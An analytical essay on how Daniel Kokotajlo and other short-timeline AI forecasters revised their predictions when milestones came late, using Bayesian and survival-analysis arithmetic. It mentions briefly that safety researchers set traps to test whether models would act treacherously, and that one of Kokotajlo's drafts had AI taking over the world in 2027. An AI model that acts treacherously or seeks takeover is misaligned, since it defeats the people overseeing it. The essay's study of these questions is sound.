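# How short-timeline AI forecasters revised their forecasts when predicted milestones came late

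## What a late milestone should do to a forecast

Some people who study artificial intelligence professionally expect machines to be able to do the work of human experts within a few years. A forecast of when that will happen is called a timeline, and it usually spreads probabilities over many possible dates. A short-timeline forecaster puts a substantial share of that probability on human-level or stronger AI within about a decade. Several of these forecasters have also published dated predictions about earlier milestones, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year, how much money AI companies would be making, and when machines would take over writing software. Some of those dates have now passed without the predicted milestone being reached. What should a forecaster do then, and how can an outsider tell a proper revision from an excuse?

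Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best known of the group. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within three years. He is a useful subject because so much of his thinking is on record. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his forecasts back to 2018, most with quotations. His forecasts moved much earlier, then somewhat later during 2025.

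People have long accused AI skeptics of moving the goalposts. A skeptic says that only a thinking being could do some task, a machine does it, and the skeptic decides that the task never required thought. In the usual example, many people considered mastery of chess a mark of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and then came to see it as a matter of fast search. The skeptics may have been right about chess, since a machine's success can show that a task was easier than it looked. But if someone draws that lesson after every success, no success can count as evidence against their view.

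Critics say that when a predicted year arrives without the milestone, short-timeline forecasters announce a new year or explain that the old one was never really the prediction. One commenter on a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 called the exercise tea-leaf reading to keep the hype alive. Another, much friendlier, wrote that a shift from 2027 to 2031 had lost the authors some trust. Whether either complaint is fair depends on how far a forecast should move when a date passes without the milestone, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

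### Median, mode and the things forecasters measure

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. For AI timelines these are rarely the same, and an invented forecast shows why. Suppose that in January 2026 somebody assigns these chances to a milestone:

| Year | Chance it arrives then | Chance it has arrived by the end |
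|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| 2031 | 7% | 65% |
| 2032 | 5% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for the milestone (the mode), but also thinks it 74% likely that 2027 will end without it. The median is the end of 2029. It is later than the mode because the milestone can't arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late, so the forecast has a long tail of later years that are each unlikely but together hold much of the probability.

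People who hear "2027" one year and "the end of 2029" the next will report a delay, even though the first date may be the mode and the second the median of an unchanged forecast. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had done roughly this by comparing an old mode with a new median. The forecasters themselves have not always been clear about which they meant. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, said that the scenario tried to show what was most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

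Lifland and Kokotajlo also build computer models of AI progress. The median date from many runs of a model with varied inputs sometimes differs significantly from the date it gives when run once with every input at its middle value. Either date may differ from their all-things-considered forecast, in which they adjust for whatever the model leaves out. A fair comparison over time compares forecasts by the same person, for the same milestone and using the same statistic.

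Two measures of AI ability, time horizon and uplift, come up often. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a human would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes these figures. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work, so 2x means twice as fast. It can be much smaller than the share of work AI appears to do would suggest. When a reader asked how the December 2025 forecast fit with researchers' statements that AI already wrote all their code, the AI Futures Project answered that the total speed-up in AI progress was well under 1.5x and probably about 1.2x.

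Either measure can serve as a signpost, an observable event that someone says in advance should change the forecast if it happens, or if it fails to happen by a certain date. A company's revenue or a benchmark score can also serve as a signpost.

### When the only news is that it hasn't happened

Based on the table, where should the forecaster's median be if 2028 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else?

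Doctors deal with the same problem when a patient has already survived for some time. Heller (2026), in *Conditional Survival*, gives the standard rule: for someone who has lived two years after diagnosis, the chance of reaching five years is the original five-year survival probability divided by the original two-year one. For a forecast, write F(t) for the chance originally given to arrival by time t, so that 1 − F(t) is the chance of still waiting at t. The new median m′ is the date at which the chance of still waiting, given that the wait has already lasted until t, is one half:

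(1 − F(m′)) / (1 − F(t)) = 1/2

which rearranges to

F(m′) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

The forecaster had given the milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so F(t) is 0.4 and F(m′) is 0.7. The new median is the old 70th percentile, which is the end of 2032 in the table.

In January 2026 the median was four years away, and three years later it is still four years away. The forecaster has followed the rules exactly, and would have been wrong to leave the median at 2029. A slipping median therefore doesn't prove evasion, even if from outside it looks like the joke about technologies that are always the same distance in the future.

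How fast the median should slip depends on the shape of the forecast. Differentiating the formula gives a rate of f(t) / 2f(m′), where f is the probability per year, t is the current date and m′ is the new median. The median slips by more than a year per year when the year just past held over twice as much probability as a year around the new median. In the table, it slips by half a year during 2026, about 1.2 years during 2027 and about 1.3 during 2028. The biggest slips come as the years the forecaster thought most likely go by, which is also when critics are most likely to be watching.

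A late milestone can also widen the spread of a forecast. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should on average make their forecast more certain, but that they might become less confident if progress looked slower, because their uncertainty would extend over more years in the tail.

The probability of arrival by any fixed date must fall. The invented forecaster began with 58% for the end of 2030. If 2028 passes without an arrival, only 18 of the remaining 60 percentage points lie before that date, so the probability drops to 30%. Someone who still said 58% would be refusing to update, unless good news had come in meanwhile. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a forecast can rationally change when nothing happens except that time passes, because the passage of time is often evidence.

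The formula assumes that the original forecast was correct. It keeps forecasters consistent with themselves, but an outsider has no reason to make that assumption. Suppose a second forecaster had given only a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If nothing has arrived by then, that outcome was 90% likely on the second forecast and 60% likely on the first, so it favours the second forecaster by 1.5 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the first a weight of 40%. This penalty is modest, but it accumulates, and a forecaster who keeps using the formula to move the date back for a decade may be consistent but still a bad guide.

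The formula is still a useful baseline. If the median moves further than the baseline, the forecaster has taken in evidence for a later date beyond the wait itself, and if it moves less, the forecaster has taken in evidence for an earlier one. In either case, one can ask what that evidence was.

### When a signpost fails

When little of the forecast's probability has passed, the baseline hardly moves. If F(t) is 5%, the new median is the old 52.5th percentile. Someone who expected human-level AI around 2030 is usually in this position in 2025. Most of the disputed misses also fall in this range. In these cases an intermediate milestone came late, and the question is what that implies about when human-level AI will arrive.

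Bayes' rule answers it, given two numbers that the forecaster has to supply. Say the forecaster thinks it 50% likely that advanced AI comes early, by some agreed date, and names a signpost for this year. If AI is coming early, there is a 40% chance of missing the signpost anyway. If it isn't, the chance of a miss is 80%. The year ends with a miss. Then

P(early | miss) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3.

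The forecaster should drop from 50% to 33%, which is a real change but far from abandoning the view. Critics who treat one missed milestone as a refutation are also wrong, because there was a 40% chance of missing it even if the short timeline was correct.

A hit had a 60% chance if AI is early and a 20% chance if it isn't, so a hit would have raised the forecaster's probability of early AI to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The forecaster expected a hit with probability 0.4 and a miss with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% comes back to the original 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) names the general rule: the average of what you might come to believe, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal what you believe already. So if a hit would shorten a timeline, a miss has to lengthen it. Someone who is nearly sure of a hit can become only slightly more confident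 in early AI after a hit, but much less confident after a miss.

Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials, as the priest Friedrich Spee described them in 1631. A wicked life was taken to show that the accused was guilty, and so was a good one, since witches were thought to feign virtue. Spee was confessor to many of the condemned, so he could see that the accusers argued both ways. Someone who heard a single case would hear only one of these arguments, and it might sound reasonable. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

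In AI forecasting, it is tempting to adjust the two numbers after a miss. If our forecaster now says that the signpost was never very informative, and that it would have been missed 75% of the time even if AI were arriving early, the forecast falls only from 50% to 48%. But with those numbers, a hit would have raised it by only about six points, to 56%. That contradicts what the forecaster said last year if they were telling everyone that a hit would be a big deal.

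Sometimes a milestone is uninformative, and people can disagree in good faith about when that is so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence about human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. The same missed score should therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Mechanize's. An outsider can't determine how much a forecaster should update, so it matters a great deal whether the forecaster decided that beforehand.

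Conservation of expected evidence allows a forecaster to revise in the same direction several times in a row. It requires only that the expected change in a belief be zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property. A commenter in *What's BLUF?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly makes this point against Yudkowsky's suggestion that a good reasoner's beliefs should look like a random walk, as likely to step one way as the other. For example, as long as a milestone has not arrived, the probability that it will arrive by 2030 slowly falls, and if it does arrive, the probability jumps to 100%. The many small decreases balance the possible large increase, so three postponements in a row are by themselves weak evidence of bias.

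### What experts do in practice

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting about 28,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts, and published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. The experts were generally overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% confident about happened about 70% of the time.

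Tetlock's test of how experts responded to surprises bears on late milestones. He had asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He could then apply Bayes' rule, as in the signpost example, to work out how far each of them should move. According to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the signpost example, where the correct move is from 50% to 33%, a typical fox would stop at about 40% and a typical hedgehog at about 47%.

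CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises the chapter's list of experts' defenses for failed predictions as off on timing, close call and bad luck. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), adds "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances" and "I'll be proved right later". Any of these can be true, but the experts used them selectively, which shows that they were defenses. Collins notes that experts often called their own misses near misses, but almost none of them said the same of a rival's. Tetlock also adjusted his scoring to give credit for some of these excuses, and the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes.

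The "off on timing" defense matters most here because it is so natural to say of AI that the trend is real, the outcome is fixed, and only the schedule was wrong. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs similarly argued that his questions covered too short a period for the deep trends to show. Tetlock answered that the hedgehogs believed in contradictory trends, so most of them had to be wrong in the long run as well.

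The excuse is even weaker for a timeline. A political expert who predicts that a regime will fall, and is three years out, was at least right that it would fall. A timeline forecast is only about when something will happen, so a forecaster who got the timing wrong got the whole forecast wrong. The one good version of the defense is to point to the odds given in advance. The invented forecaster in the table gave a 60% chance to arrival after 2028, and can cite that number if 2028 ends without an arrival. But this works only if the number was public beforehand, because many of Tetlock's experts remembered, presumably sincerely, giving higher odds to what actually happened than they really had.

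It would be a mistake to apply the 59% and the 19% directly to AI forecasters. Tetlock's experts were answering a survey, often without much thought and with little at stake, whereas people who publish AI timelines have usually thought about them for years and attached their names to them. That may make them more careful, but it may also give them more reason to defend their forecasts.

### Four questions to put to each case

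The arithmetic and Tetlock's results suggest what to look for when a date has passed.

1. Was the prediction specific and dated? If not, there is nothing to update on. A reader of the December 2025 forecast asked the AI Futures Project whether anyone could test it before either the automation of coding or the end of 2031, and wanted smaller milestones with a named forecaster attached to each.

2. Did the forecast move in the required direction? Lateness should push it later and earliness should pull it earlier, and this binds a skeptic whose predicted slowdown fails to appear as much as it binds Kokotajlo. Other news can outweigh a miss, but then the forecaster should be able to say what the news was.

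3. Did it move by the amount stated in advance? Hardly anyone states an amount. Where somebody did, this is much the most telling of the four, and where nobody did, the survival formula at least gives the change that the wait alone would justify.

4. Did the definition or the measure change after the result was known? There can be good grounds for a change. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* authors use coding uplift alongside time horizon, and argue that it is much clearer what level of uplift would amount to full automation of coding than what time horizon would. That may well be so. The check is whether the forecaster also reports how the prediction fared on the old measure, and whether they would have found the old measure wanting if it had come out in their favour.

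## The 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like" and how it scored

On 6 August 2021, almost sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a history of the next five years on the forum LessWrong. He was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote the piece for a workshop on stories of this kind. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explains that he wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He thought most authors pick an ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He also wanted to find out which of his expectations stopped making sense once he attached dates and numbers to them.

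A story built this way will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. If each year's chapter has a 70% chance of being roughly right when all the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are roughly right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from the story. He challenged anyone who later held this against him to show a similarly detailed story that they had written in 2021 and that turned out more accurate.

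That demand is reasonable if the question is whether he forecasts better than his critics. It helps less in deciding how far to trust his timeline, since he could be better than every rival and still expect things several years too soon. The warning about divergence is legitimate, though, because of conservation of expected evidence. If he really thought a close match unlikely, a poor match should lower a reader's opinion of him only slightly, much less than a close match would raise it.

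### What he expected, year by year

Kokotajlo expected GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to be obsolete in 2022. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would have models of a similar size that were trained on images and video as well as text. Companies would turn them into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and intellectuals would dismiss them as shallow. People would dream of assistants that could go online and buy a USB stick on request, but these would not really work yet. He also expected the first "bureaucracies" to appear, programs in which several copies of a model pass work to one another. Developers now call them agent frameworks.

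In the story, the largest models by 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Training one would take a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which revenue would recoup within a year or so. The hype would be "insane", although most of the new apps would not work. Self-driving cars and drone delivery would still not be coming any time soon.

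The chapter for 2024 describes a lull. Nobody trains a substantially bigger model, and the largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Some of the apps that failed in 2023 start working, but hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly. The chip shortage eases because the industry has built many new factories, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Political campaigns and governments use AI for propaganda on a large scale in the months before what Kokotajlo called "Harris' election", which Kamala Harris in fact lost.

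In the story's version of 2025, AI reaches human expert level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers put a large language model inside a bigger system and train the whole system to pursue goals. They care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to see whether the models will behave treacherously, and get confusing results that people can cite for almost any conclusion.

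The same technology finally makes AI assistants work in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and some have a companion that plays video games with them. The stock market goes wild and chips run short again, but world economic growth has not accelerated. The internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. The Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" set of internet services with its own email, payments and social network. Chatbots have learned to tell a consistent story about their feelings and what they want.

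He stopped at 2026 because AI took over the world in his draft for 2027, which he found difficult and confusing to write about. He posted the earlier years first and never finished the rest. He disclosed this in a December 2022 note under *What 2026 looks like*, and added that his median when he wrote the story was about 2029. He had noticed readers with timelines of twenty years or more calling the story about right, and thought they hadn't seen where it was heading.

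The chapter that matters most for timelines was therefore not public in 2021, so nobody can grade it as an advance prediction. His median is better documented, because the AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts quotes a November 2020 statement in which he gave roughly even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. A takeover in 2027 is compatible with a median of 2029, since the most likely year usually falls before the median.

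### One grader, one hour, 35 predictions

In February 2025 a LessWrong user went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and noted anything that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 items, from the compute figure for 2024 to the sentence "The hype is building". The user scored each item for correctness, from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right), and for difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Both scales came from the research group Arb, which had used them to grade well-known futurists.

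| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The counts for each year are the grader's, and the means and the bottom row are calculated from them. The grader's own bottom row lists 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which adds up to 33, but gives the total as 35. A reader noticed the error and proposed 37, which is also wrong. The published mean correctness is 1.43, but the yearly rows give 1.34. The grader changed several scores after showing a first version to Eli Lifland, which may explain the discrepancies. In both sets of numbers, a little over half of the predictions were right and about a fifth were wrong.

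This is a good result for a story that its author expected to fail quickly, but the grading was cursory. The grader spent roughly an hour on all of it, less than two minutes per prediction, and relied mostly on intuition with an occasional quick search. Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, did not review every item or endorse every score. Some scores are also open to dispute. The grader considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a reader replied that it had seemed completely right.

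How accurate the compute prediction looks depends on which model it is compared with. The grader ranked it among the most impressive predictions, but originally compared it with a model trained on 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted amount. A reader suggested xAI's Grok-2, which used about 3×10²⁵ FLOP and fits much better. The estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* imply nearly 2×10²⁶ FLOP for the training run that probably produced OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, which would make the prediction about four times too low. That would still be a good result after three years of rapid growth. AI companies rarely publish these figures, so it is hard to determine how accurate the prediction was.

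For context, the grader compared Kokotajlo with Isaac Asimov, whom Arb had assessed. Asimov's mean correctness was 0.82. On "smartness", which multiplies correctness by difficulty, Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while the predictions graded here were for less than three and a half years ahead. The grader called the comparison somewhat unfair, which understates the problem. A more useful comparison would be with other people who followed AI closely in 2021, scored on the same 35 items. The difficulty scores were meant to stand in for this comparison, but the grader assigned them in 2025, when it was hard to remember how surprising something would have seemed in 2021.

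Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, was more enthusiastic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he said Kokotajlo had got it all right, then listed three exceptions. Export controls and strong Diplomacy play both came in late 2022, well before the story had them, and the rise in AI propaganda did not happen. He left out the chip factories and the end of the shortage, which the grader had listed among the worst misses about five weeks earlier. He also dated the story two years before ChatGPT. "About half right, and right about the main technical direction" would have been more accurate.

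### Why accuracy fell

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The decline is unsurprising, and the grader expected it. Later years are harder to predict, and each chapter of the story assumes the ones before it, so early mistakes carry forward. The subject matter also changes, with much of the 2024 chapter about propaganda and censorship. The grader's impression was that claims about society did worse than claims about specific technology.

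The sample is also small. Randomly assigning the 25 predictions for 2022 and 2024 to the two years would put 2022 at least this far ahead about 11% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence of any decline, and even weaker evidence that Kokotajlo's picture of AI was getting steadily worse.

More importantly, a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether AI was moving slower or faster than he expected, and the two errors call for opposite revisions to his timelines.

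| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Many new chip factories | 2024 | Most came late |
| An end to the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda on a large scale | 2024–2026 | Much less than he feared, as far as anyone can tell |
| An internet divided into ideological territories | 2026 | Did not happen |
| Chatbots that play video games with their users | 2026 | Not a significant product |
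| US controls on chip exports to China | 2024 | Late 2022 |
| Expert-level play at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | 2026 | Passed before 2026 |

The late and missing items mostly concern construction, politics and consumer products. The chip factories affect timelines most directly, because AI developers need chips. According to the grader, seven new factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Taken alone, that is a reason to expect AI somewhat later. The failure of propaganda to take off is much weaker evidence about when machines will match human experts.

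Kokotajlo gave little weight to the Diplomacy milestone, although it looks like the best evidence for a shorter timeline among the early items, since it concerns what AI can do and came three years ahead of schedule. In the story, a general language model learns Diplomacy, and the same technique then produces useful assistants. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, was specialised for the one game and played against people who didn't know it was a machine. Kokotajlo concluded that the milestone had come sooner than he expected but in a less general way. This kind of reinterpretation after the fact deserves suspicion, but here it worked against his own position, because a forecaster looking for excuses to shorten his timeline would have counted the milestone as a full three years early.

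Progress in AI ability itself also came later than Kokotajlo had predicted. Around the end of 2022, a commenter objected that GPT-3 wasn't really obsolete yet and that Kokotajlo should move his forecasts slightly later. He replied that GPT-3 was obsolete in some sense, since there was little reason left to use the original version, but admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use. By 2025, however, the grader's impression was that the story had been too pessimistic about what AI could do.

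### What he conceded in 2026

The evaluation stopped at 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (*Asterisk*, 2026), Clara Collier went through the whole story with Kokotajlo, including its last two years. She told him she found its accuracy frightening. He said it had turned out closer to reality than he had expected, and that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

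Several predictions for 2025 and 2026 did well. Developers shifted their attention to making models work for longer before answering. Safety researchers contrived situations in which a model could gain from treachery, and people argued about what the results meant. AI agents that could use computers and browse the web arrived in 2025, and Kokotajlo and Collier agreed that 2026 was the year of the AI assistant.

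He admitted he was wrong about how the agents would be developed. He had expected developers to train language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. He also dropped his prediction of video game companions, because processing a game's images in real time is very expensive and a chatbot that could play Minecraft with its users would not bring OpenAI much extra revenue. He said he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. Playing the games also turned out to be harder than he had assumed. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 beat the children's game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, and needed about 112,000 steps.

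Kokotajlo had begun to back away from the propaganda prediction by December 2022. In a thread under *Updating my AI timelines*, a critic argued that the public would grow cynical and that social changes of this size take far longer than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he had probably come round to the critic's view. This was more than a year before 2024 began, which is much better than discovering the prediction's flaws in 2025. He told Collier that he had basically missed, and that the prediction of a divided internet had failed. Musk's purchase of Twitter had moved in that direction, but plenty of people on the left stayed.

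He then became less sure. He told Collier that AI propaganda might be as large as he had said without anyone realising it, or it might be negligible. Some uncertainty is appropriate because, as he pointed out, the people running bot farms don't publish papers about it. But he had predicted conspicuous effects by 2026, with politicians paralysed and people looking back on 2021 as golden days, so propaganda that nobody noticed would not make his prediction right. To his credit, he still said he was probably wrong overall.

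Kokotajlo claimed partial success in predicting how chatbots would describe themselves. He had predicted that companies would begin by punishing inconsistent answers, and that bots that flatly denied having feelings would lose out because people find them boring. Companies did start with flat denials, and some have since tried other approaches. But he had expected market pressure to drive the change, and Collier pointed out that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have acted out of conviction. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

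Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, although he thought his predictions were too vague to say by how much. Collier then suggested that people with short timelines may be right about software but still underestimate how long it takes to do anything in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said that billions of people were using chatbots when he had predicted hundreds of millions, and that he had predicted no effect on economic growth by 2026. He concluded that he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

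Collier pointed out that she hadn't asked about penetration. People can start using a chatbot in a minute on a phone they already own, so the speed of adoption isn't evidence of how long it takes to build a factory. Kokotajlo's second, more relevant answer was that factories were only one physical prediction among many he could have made, that he had never claimed there would be robots everywhere, and that he had predicted no self-driving cars. This is a fair defense of the 2021 story, which contains little about physical construction, but it doesn't justify calling the objection a myth. The story's one clear prediction about the speed of building things was too optimistic. One case can't establish a general bias, but it is a reason to check for the same error in any forecast that depends on factories, power stations or robots.

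Collier also asked how much the story's success should make her trust *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said the earlier story covered a few technological transitions, from models that predict text to models that write it, then to models that reason in text, and then to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more transitions, including AI that automates AI research. His success with the first set is some evidence about the second, but the later transitions have no precedent and he had no record of predicting anything like them.

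### The move to 2027 and a condition stated in advance

How well the story scored is a separate question from whether Kokotajlo revised his timeline properly. His median moved from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022, as the first of the story's five years was ending. The AI Futures Project places the change around the time he joined OpenAI. In his note under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines had shortened somewhat, and that most of the update came from public information rather than from what he had seen inside the company. The note does not give the 2027 figure, which comes from later statements.

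If the evidence was mostly public, an outsider should be able to follow his reasoning, but he didn't set it out in the note. He mentioned that Diplomacy had come early, which he discounted, and that the reception of ChatGPT had put his chatbot predictions back on track. But being on track is a reason to leave a median roughly where it is, and he had also admitted that the public models were weaker than he expected. He may well have had good grounds for moving his median two years earlier, and the progress of the next few months was consistent with the move. But the record doesn't show which evidence led him to do so, so we can't check whether the change was the right size.

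The thread in which Kokotajlo partly conceded on propaganda does contain a condition stated in advance. The critic had predicted that the short timelines common on LessWrong would soon clash with reality. Kokotajlo asked which parts of his story the critic disagreed with, and the critic replied year by year. The reply was sixteen months late for the 2021 challenge, but it was the nearest thing to a rival story in these exchanges. The critic expected AI applications to stay in a "twilight of almost working" and AI to handle only short, self-contained tasks. The two largely agreed on some other points, and Kokotajlo told the critic to withdraw the claim about a clash with reality. The critic said it had been a vague statement, not meant literally.

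The critic was right about propaganda but wrong about agents. Kokotajlo did better on agents, but he said in the thread that he expected the USB stick purchase to work fine by 2024, which was too early. By his own later account, good web-browsing agents began to appear in 2025.

He also told the critic that if 2026 looked more or less as he had described, he would be saying that AGI was very near. He didn't say how much of the story would have to come true or how many years "very near" meant, though in his unfinished draft the world of 2026 had one year left. In January 2026, when the assistants he had predicted were working but the propaganda he had predicted was mostly absent, he put his median at December 2030. That was about five years away, compared with about eight when he wrote the story.

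## Update rules stated in a 2023 debate, and what happened to them

In November 2023 Kokotajlo took part in *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues), a written debate between three forecasters with very different timelines. Near the end, all three considered the same imagined sequence of events and wrote down the probability they would give to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) after each step. Few other records come as close to a controlled test, since anyone can compare what the three later believed with what they had said they would believe.

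### Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated the debate. Kokotajlo's opponents were Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had drafted a well-known report on AI timelines, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, who later co-founded Mechanize. Habryka asked in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2037) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

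Kokotajlo and Cotra both forecast AGI by estimating how much computation it needs and when companies will have that much. They differed mainly over how much extra scale and "schlep" (tedious practical work) it would take to turn a promising model into a dependable worker. Cotra said that since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would become valuable products. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo told her that she was right about this and he had been wrong. He had assumed that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, and he thought this mistake pushed things back by a few years. Yet his median was still 2027, the same as eleven months earlier. He didn't say whether he had already allowed for the delay or other news had offset it.

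Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on computation captured most of what mattered, in which case he would more or less agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales, so his forecast was extremely wide. He gave a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

Cotra and Erdil both complained that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody would halve the slope of a long-running trend because of it. He suggested that Cotra and Erdil allowed for delay by multiplying the expected wait, whereas he would add about three years. One of them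 agreed with that description and called adding a pretty bad method unless there was some special reason for it. The dispute mattered when they looked back in 2026.

Cotra remarked that it was hard to argue about whether Kokotajlo's scenario deserved 25% or 50%, because so little evidence separates the two. By Bayes' rule, a single observation that is three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false would raise 25% to 50%. It is easier to ask what people would have to see before they agreed, and Kokotajlo proposed a way to do that.

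### The scenario and the credences

He wrote a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence less than three years away, and asked each participant what probability they would give to "AGI by 2027" if events had followed the scenario up to each stage.

| Stage | Date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Q1 2024 | A company releases a bigger, better model than GPT-4 that can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
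| 2 | Q3 2024 | Further training makes it a general assistant that works in the background, with an impact like ChatGPT's | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Q1 2025 | A bigger model again, in better supporting software, plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Q3 2025 | Most kinks are gone. The model keeps learning from customers' tasks, and many millions treat it as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
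| 5 | Q1 2026 | The next version does almost all the AI research inside its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's updates are spread fairly evenly, because she found the whole scenario plausible and mainly doubted that each stage would come so soon. Erdil would stay sceptical until AI was doing the research itself, then raise his estimate by 65 points.

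These numbers also limit how likely each person can have thought the scenario was. The credence at stage 0 includes the chance that stage 4 arrives on time and AGI follows, so it must be at least the chance of reaching stage 4 on time multiplied by the credence at stage 4. The chance of reaching stage 4 on time is therefore at most 50/90, or 56%, for Kokotajlo, 27% for Cotra, and 20% for Erdil.

None of the participants said what they would believe if a stage failed to arrive. Conservation of expected evidence implies a revision, but its size depends on how likely they thought the stage was, which none of them gave. Suppose Kokotajlo thought there was a 30% chance that stages 1 and 2 would both come on time. He would have risen to 65% if they did, so if they didn't, he should have dropped from 50% to (0.50 − 0.30 × 0.65) / 0.70, or about 44%. If he thought it 50% likely, he should have dropped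 to 35%.

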